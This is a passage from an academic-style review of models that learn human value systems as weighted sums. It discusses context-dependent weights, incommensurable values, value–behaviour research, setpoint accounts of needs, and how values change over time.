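Osman and D'Inverno's taxonomies let people discuss priorities at whatever level of generality they understand best. But a hierarchy doesn't necessarily express more than a weighted sum. Suppose fairness has a weight of 0.6, divided equally between reciprocity and equal workload, and safety has a weight of 0.4. If every level takes a weighted average, the result is an ordinary weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for reciprocity, 0.3 for equal workload and 0.4 for safety. The hierarchy can express more only if some level combines its parts differently, for instance by taking the lowest score. Somebody must also build the taxonomy and choose the rules for combining scores.

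### Weights that change with context

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, an extended abstract for an AAAI symposium, let an agent's weights depend on the situation. Their example is a route for a leisure trip or a business trip. In context c, option e has the score

U(c, e) = w₁(c)A₁(e) + … + wₘ(c)Aₘ(e)

In the proposed architecture, a model shared by the whole society computes the alignment scores from features of the option, and a separate model for each agent computes the weights from features of the context. Both would learn from comparisons, as in the group's other work, except that the agent's own choices would be labelled with their contexts. The abstract reports no experiments and leaves tests on real route choices to future work.

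The authors see a danger in letting the weights vary freely with context. If the context includes the time of day, the model might assign different priorities at 9:00 and 9:01. It could then explain almost any choice by treating the circumstances as a new context. The authors suggest using clusters or readable rules to limit how many contexts have their own weights. A fair test would check whether the model can predict choices in contexts that were not in the training data.

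Letting the weights change with context does not solve the problem of the dents, because within each context the model is still a weighted sum and never selects (0.4, 0.4) over both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The alignment scores also do not depend on context. If "comfort" means legroom on a long trip and few transfers on a short one, the model has to represent that difference as a change in priorities.

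*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) presents a method in which the context determines the order of objectives. The method has been tested in simulation and on a mobile robot. A robot could get stuck if one context sent it into a corridor and the next sent it back, so the algorithm combines the separate policies into one without cycles. The contexts and their orderings must be known already or obtained from experts' data. Choosing them is partly an ethical question, as the paper acknowledges.

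### What the simulated societies left out

The experiments with simulated societies could not test any of these limits. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represented every agent's values as a weighted sum, so the agents' best policies all lay on the convex part of the Pareto front. None of the agents preferred a policy on a concave part of the front, refused a trade-off on principle or judged an outcome by its worst value. The researchers, including Vamplew, leave non-linear and context-dependent value systems to future research.

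An agent who preferred (0.4, 0.4) to both extremes would be a harder test, because no set of weights can reproduce both preferences.

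## Do the learned weights describe what people value?

If a weighted sum predicts a person's choices, its weights may describe what that person values or only summarise patterns in their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues claim only that their model can represent the outcomes of people's deliberation about values, and they have not yet tested this hypothesis in real-world settings.

Accurate prediction is still not enough to confirm the hypothesis. People make many choices without deliberating, so a model could fit all of a commuter's journeys and still fail to predict what the commuter would conclude after thinking about safety and fuel. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could ask people to consider a set of options carefully, perhaps in discussion with others, and check whether weights learned from their everyday choices predict what they decide. The Swiss train survey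 recorded only choices, so it cannot serve as this test.

### Behaviour that comes from something else

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list as a limitation that needs and personal goals can only break ties between values in their model. Suppose a nurse has to be at work by seven and takes the fastest road every morning. The learner will give efficiency nearly all the weight, although the nurse may care more about saving fuel and not have time to take a slower road.

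If the learner has the deadline as an input, it can exclude the routes that would make the nurse late. The nurse's choice among the remaining routes is then evidence of their priorities again. This works for constraints researchers can observe, but habit and ignorance are harder to observe. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that models based on preferences mix values with other signals and so treat an addiction as an authentic preference.

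*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so get two, even though they understand the rule. A value learner that judged by what they receive would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests modelling many such mistakes as the result of limited time and attention. A learner could then treat a route that a driver planned the evening before as better evidence of the driver's values than one chosen in a hurry. But behaviour alone cannot confirm this assumption about how people plan.

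Psychologists have measured how far people act on the values they say they hold. They ask people to rate the importance of values such as those on Schwartz's list, then compare the ratings with what the same people do. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, report that earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations. In three studies of everyday behaviour, Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that the strength of the link depends on the value:

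| Link between the value and behaviour that expresses it | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

For comparison, Soutter et al. (2020) report a typical correlation of just under 0.40 between environmental attitudes and behaviour. At 0.40, differences in attitude account for 16 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A broad value such as universalism is less closely tied to any particular action, so it should predict behaviour less well.

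Weights learned from behaviour will often differ from what people say matters to them, but these findings do not show that the weights are wrong. Neither source is always better. If nearly everybody locks the front door, we learn little from that behaviour about who cares most about security, and may learn more from a questionnaire. But people may exaggerate their concern for others on a questionnaire.

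Lee and colleagues found that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger when the value is more important to people. This held even for behaviour under strong constraints, such as how much people spend on clothing and footwear. If the same is true of learned weights, a large weight is better evidence that someone holds a value than a small weight is that they don't care about it. However, the study relied on self-reported behaviour, and someone who values adventure may remember being more adventurous than they were. *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values* (Fischer, 2017), a review of the field, describes the link in self-reports as moderate, especially where people face few social and environmental constraints.

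### Judgements made by intuition

Haidt argues that most moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people usually construct reasons for them afterwards. Sotala retells one of Haidt's cases, in which an adult brother and sister secretly sleep together once, using two forms of contraception. Most people condemn this immediately. Some cite the danger of birth defects, despite the contraception.

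A weighted sum could predict intuitive judgements as well as considered ones if the same features always provoke feelings of the same strength. But feelings depend on what people are paying attention to. In another of Haidt's examples, abortion feels wrong to many people when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. A survey that mentions the fetus first might therefore produce different weights from one that mentions the woman first. Researchers could check this by giving each version to a random half of the participants. *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* lists accessibility, roughly how readily a value comes to mind, as one of three principles that connect values with behaviour.

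Haidt allows that people may reason when their intuitions conflict, considering the problem from both sides until one feels right. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note that moral judgements often require complex reasoning when emotions conflict. Trade-offs between values are conflicts of this kind, so a weighted sum may describe them better than it describes cases where one strong feeling decides the judgement.

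Haidt's account also weakens the check of showing people the weights and asking whether they are right, because someone who constructs reasons after choosing might accept the wrong weights as readily as the right ones. A safer check is to change the supposed reason, as in the example of the two hybrid car buyers, and see whether the choice changes.

### Options that people cannot rank

A weighted sum ranks every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, argue that people sometimes can't rank two options because they have no common scale for the values involved. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*. In their example, a person chooses between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally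 good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to distinguish being unable to compare two options from being indifferent between them, which is to improve one option slightly. For example, the person could be made a little more secure at home. Someone who was indifferent between staying and moving should now prefer to stay. Someone who could not compare them may still be unable to, even though they clearly prefer staying with the extra security to staying without it. A learner that records "I can't say" as a tie would then receive contradictory data, because staying would tie with moving both before and after the improvement.

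One solution is to represent the person by a range of weights and infer a preference only when every set of weights in the range gives the same ranking. Suppose staying scores 9 on freedom and 2 on security, moving scores 2 and 9, and the weight on freedom may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Depending on the weight, staying scores anywhere from 1.4 points less than moving to 1.4 points more, so the model makes no prediction. If staying offered another 0.5 points of security, the range would be from 1.1 points less to 1.6 points more, and the options would still be unranked. But staying with the extra security scores higher than staying without it under every weight in the range. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utility functions of this general kind, which give intervals instead of single numbers, and cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

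Such a range is easy to confuse with one caused by too little data. More answers will narrow a range caused by missing data, but not one that reflects the person's own inability to compare the options. The person may still have to choose, and a learner could predict the choice, but that would not show that they value the chosen option more.

Some people refuse on principle to compare certain values. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied *taboo trade-offs*, which set a sacred value, such as a human life, against money. People often react with outrage to the mere proposal. A learner can only treat a refusal as evidence that the offer was too low, because a weighted sum implies that some price would be acceptable. But drivers do accept small risks to life to save time, and hospitals with limited budgets have to decide how much to spend on each patient. Weights could predict these decisions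 well even if the people who made them rejected the price of a life that the weights imply.

People may also form preferences only when someone asks about them. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Weights learned from a person's choices could likewise differ from those learned from their ratings or observed behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. Those values could still be stable. If several ways of asking produce similar weights, the weights are less likely to result from how the question was asked.

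### One word with two meanings

*Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites a finding that people in Turkey consider equality as important as people elsewhere do, but gender equality less important. If most questions in a survey were about the treatment of women, a model with one shared meaning of equality would assign Turkish respondents a lower weight for equality in general.

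Such an error can be large. Suppose Eva and Finn both give fairness a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2, but Eva takes fairness to mean an equal workload, while Finn takes it to mean a balance between what people give and what they receive. They have to divide a new job, and Eva did most of the last one. They can work equal hours, or Finn can do more and they will finish sooner.

| Plan | Fairness as equal workload | Fairness as balanced exchange | Speed |
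|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn does more | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Eva prefers equal hours under her own understanding of fairness, with a total of 0.8 against 0.1. Finn prefers to do more under his, with a total of 0.9 against 0. If the shared grounding defines fairness as an equal workload, the learner can fit Finn's choice only by giving fairness a weight of at most 1/3. Finn will then appear to care much less about fairness than Eva does, although they care about it equally.

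The simplest way to discover the mistake is to ask both of them which plan is fairer. The group's algorithms for societies already collect such judgements, but coherence averages them over everybody. Calculating coherence separately for each person would show who disagrees with the shared grounding.

A learner that has only people's choices can look for choices that no set of weights explains. Suppose both plans were equally fast. Anyone who gave some weight to the shared meaning of fairness would choose equal hours, and anyone who gave it none would be indifferent. If Finn consistently chose to do more, no weights could explain it, because weights cannot be negative. A value missing from the list, such as generosity, could explain his choices, but the researcher would still have to ask him to find out.

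Observing both people in another setting also helps. Suppose neither owes the other anything, so both meanings of fairness favour equal hours, and an uneven division is now a full point faster. Finn will still choose equal hours, which implies a weight of at least 1/2 on fairness. His weight appears to have jumped from at most 1/3 because the first estimate used the wrong meaning. If he cared less about fairness than Eva, he would probably care less in both settings.

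A shared grounding may be safer for some values than for others. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used data on 176,216 people in 78 countries and found that a focus on other people was linked to helpful behaviour fairly consistently across countries. The link between helpful behaviour and self-focused motives, such as a desire for power, varied much more. Different circumstances could explain some of this variation even if people everywhere agreed about what power means.

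### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences do not adequately represent human values. A preference only ranks one option above another and does not include the reason. Philosophers call concepts such as "helpful" and "honest" *thick* because they describe an action as well as evaluate it.

They propose to model human decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately on each relevant concept, then combines these evaluations into an overall ranking where possible, and finally chooses an action. The Madrid group's model is a special case of this scheme, with alignment functions for the first stage and a weighted sum for the second. Part of the criticism does not apply to this model, because it keeps the values separate and they can be given as reasons.

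The difference lies mainly in the second stage. Fixed weights imply the same trade-off between two values everywhere, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect trade-offs to depend on the context and sometimes not to exist. They also doubt that observable features are enough for the first stage. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. A network that scores stretches of road by type and length doesn't need to model other people's goals.

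Full-Stack Alignment also argues for thick models of value, but describes them as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. There is therefore little evidence yet on whether they would predict people's judgements better than a weighted sum does.

### Values that follow from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about far more than their behaviour can show. We can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if the stranger has never encountered one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody wants, such as health. The paper argues that values have a rational structure. People value many outcomes because they expect them to lead to other outcomes they care about, so an observer can infer one value from another.

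In the paper's formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Take Miriam, who gets vaccinated only to avoid flu. Suppose flu has a value of −10, staying well has a value of 0, and she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Its value to her is then −10 × 0.05 − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5. If she comes to believe that the vaccine doesn't work, its value falls to zero, although she minds flu as much as before.

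A model that lists vaccination as a separate value would record this as a change in her priorities. The Madrid group's model can avoid this error by listing only health and scoring vaccination by its expected effect on health. But it uses the same scores for everyone, so if two people disagree about whether the vaccine works, the one who refuses it will seem to care less about health.

Sotala gives a related legal example. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A record of earlier preferences would have contained only the old rule, but to decide whether that rule should apply to aircraft, one needs to know why people wanted it.

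The structure de Font-Reaulx describes is more useful for predicting what people want than how they set priorities. From Miriam's wish to avoid both flu and a day off work, we can infer that she will value whatever prevents them, but not how she would trade one off against the other. A learner would still need something like weights for the basic values. The paper cites neuroscience to support its picture of the mind, but does not test whether the method predicts people's values more accurately.

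### Feelings and needs

Sotala defines human values as mental concepts that carry positive or negative feelings because people have come to associate them with rewards. These feelings depend on circumstances. Someone alone at night may find a familiar route unpleasant, and rats that usually dislike very salty water start to like it when their bodies lack salt.

Feelings can also spread from one concept to another. A driver who has an accident on a highway may become afraid of similar roads. The driver may still give safety the same weight but now see highways as less safe. The shared grounding cannot represent one person's altered safety scores, so the learner could fit the driver's new routes only by changing the weights. Sotala acknowledges that the framework is still too general to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

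In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield give a more precise account of how needs affect choices. They propose that people and animals have desired levels, or *setpoints*, on several dimensions and try to reduce the distance between their current state and those levels. The dimensions may include hunger and thirst, but also financial stability or moral worth.

Suppose somebody is 6 points short of their desired level of money and 2 points short of their desired level of health. The straight-line distance to the desired levels is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3. The table shows how much an extra point of money or health would reduce that distance, in this state and after the person gains 5 points of money.

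| Shortfall in money and health | Reduction from a point of money | Reduction from a point of health |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The person's priorities reverse even though the setpoints have not changed. Fixed weights on points of money and health cannot predict this. Fixed weights can predict it if the score for each value is minus the square of the remaining shortfall, but then the learner has to know how far each person currently falls short. The value scores for car and train journeys contain nothing about the traveller's condition, so a change in the traveller's needs would look like a change in values.

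### When values change

Combining data from before and after a person's values change can produce weights that are wrong for both periods. If a driver's weight on efficiency falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after the birth of a child, the combined estimate may be about 0.6. Fitting the recent choices separately would show the change, though some changes are temporary. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* draws on research into *value states*, the values that matter to people at a particular moment. Repeated measurements would help distinguish value states from lasting priorities.

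New weights do not explain why somebody has changed. Suppose a commuter who has always driven starts cycling to work. Each of the accounts suggests a different cause and something that a researcher could look for:

| Account | Possible cause | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| de Font-Reaulx | The commuter now believes that cycling prevents heart disease | Evidence against this belief reverses the change |
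| Sotala | The commuter has had pleasant experiences while cycling | The liking spreads to similar activities and may outlast the original reward |
| Juechems and Summerfield | The commuter has fallen short of a desired level of fitness | The interest in cycling fades as fitness improves |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The commuter weighs comfort against health differently on the way to work | The trade-off stays the same in other settings |
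| Fischer | The employer closed the car park, so the commuter had to cycle | Concern for the environment grows after the cycling begins |

In the last row, behaviour and situations influence values, which reverses the usual direction. Fischer reviews studies of public speeches and collective rituals that suggest people often adjust their values after acting in a certain way or entering a new situation. The cooking game may be a small example, although the players who shared more after receiving help may have changed only their behaviour.

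A system that acts on the weights it learns could change the values it is supposed to measure. If a route planner sends someone along highways for a year, they may come to like highways, and the designer could mistake this for evidence that the original weights were right. Sotala considers letting a machine nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, but only if their existing values endorse this. To measure a planner's influence, researchers could give recommendations to a random half of its users and compare how the two groups' weights change.
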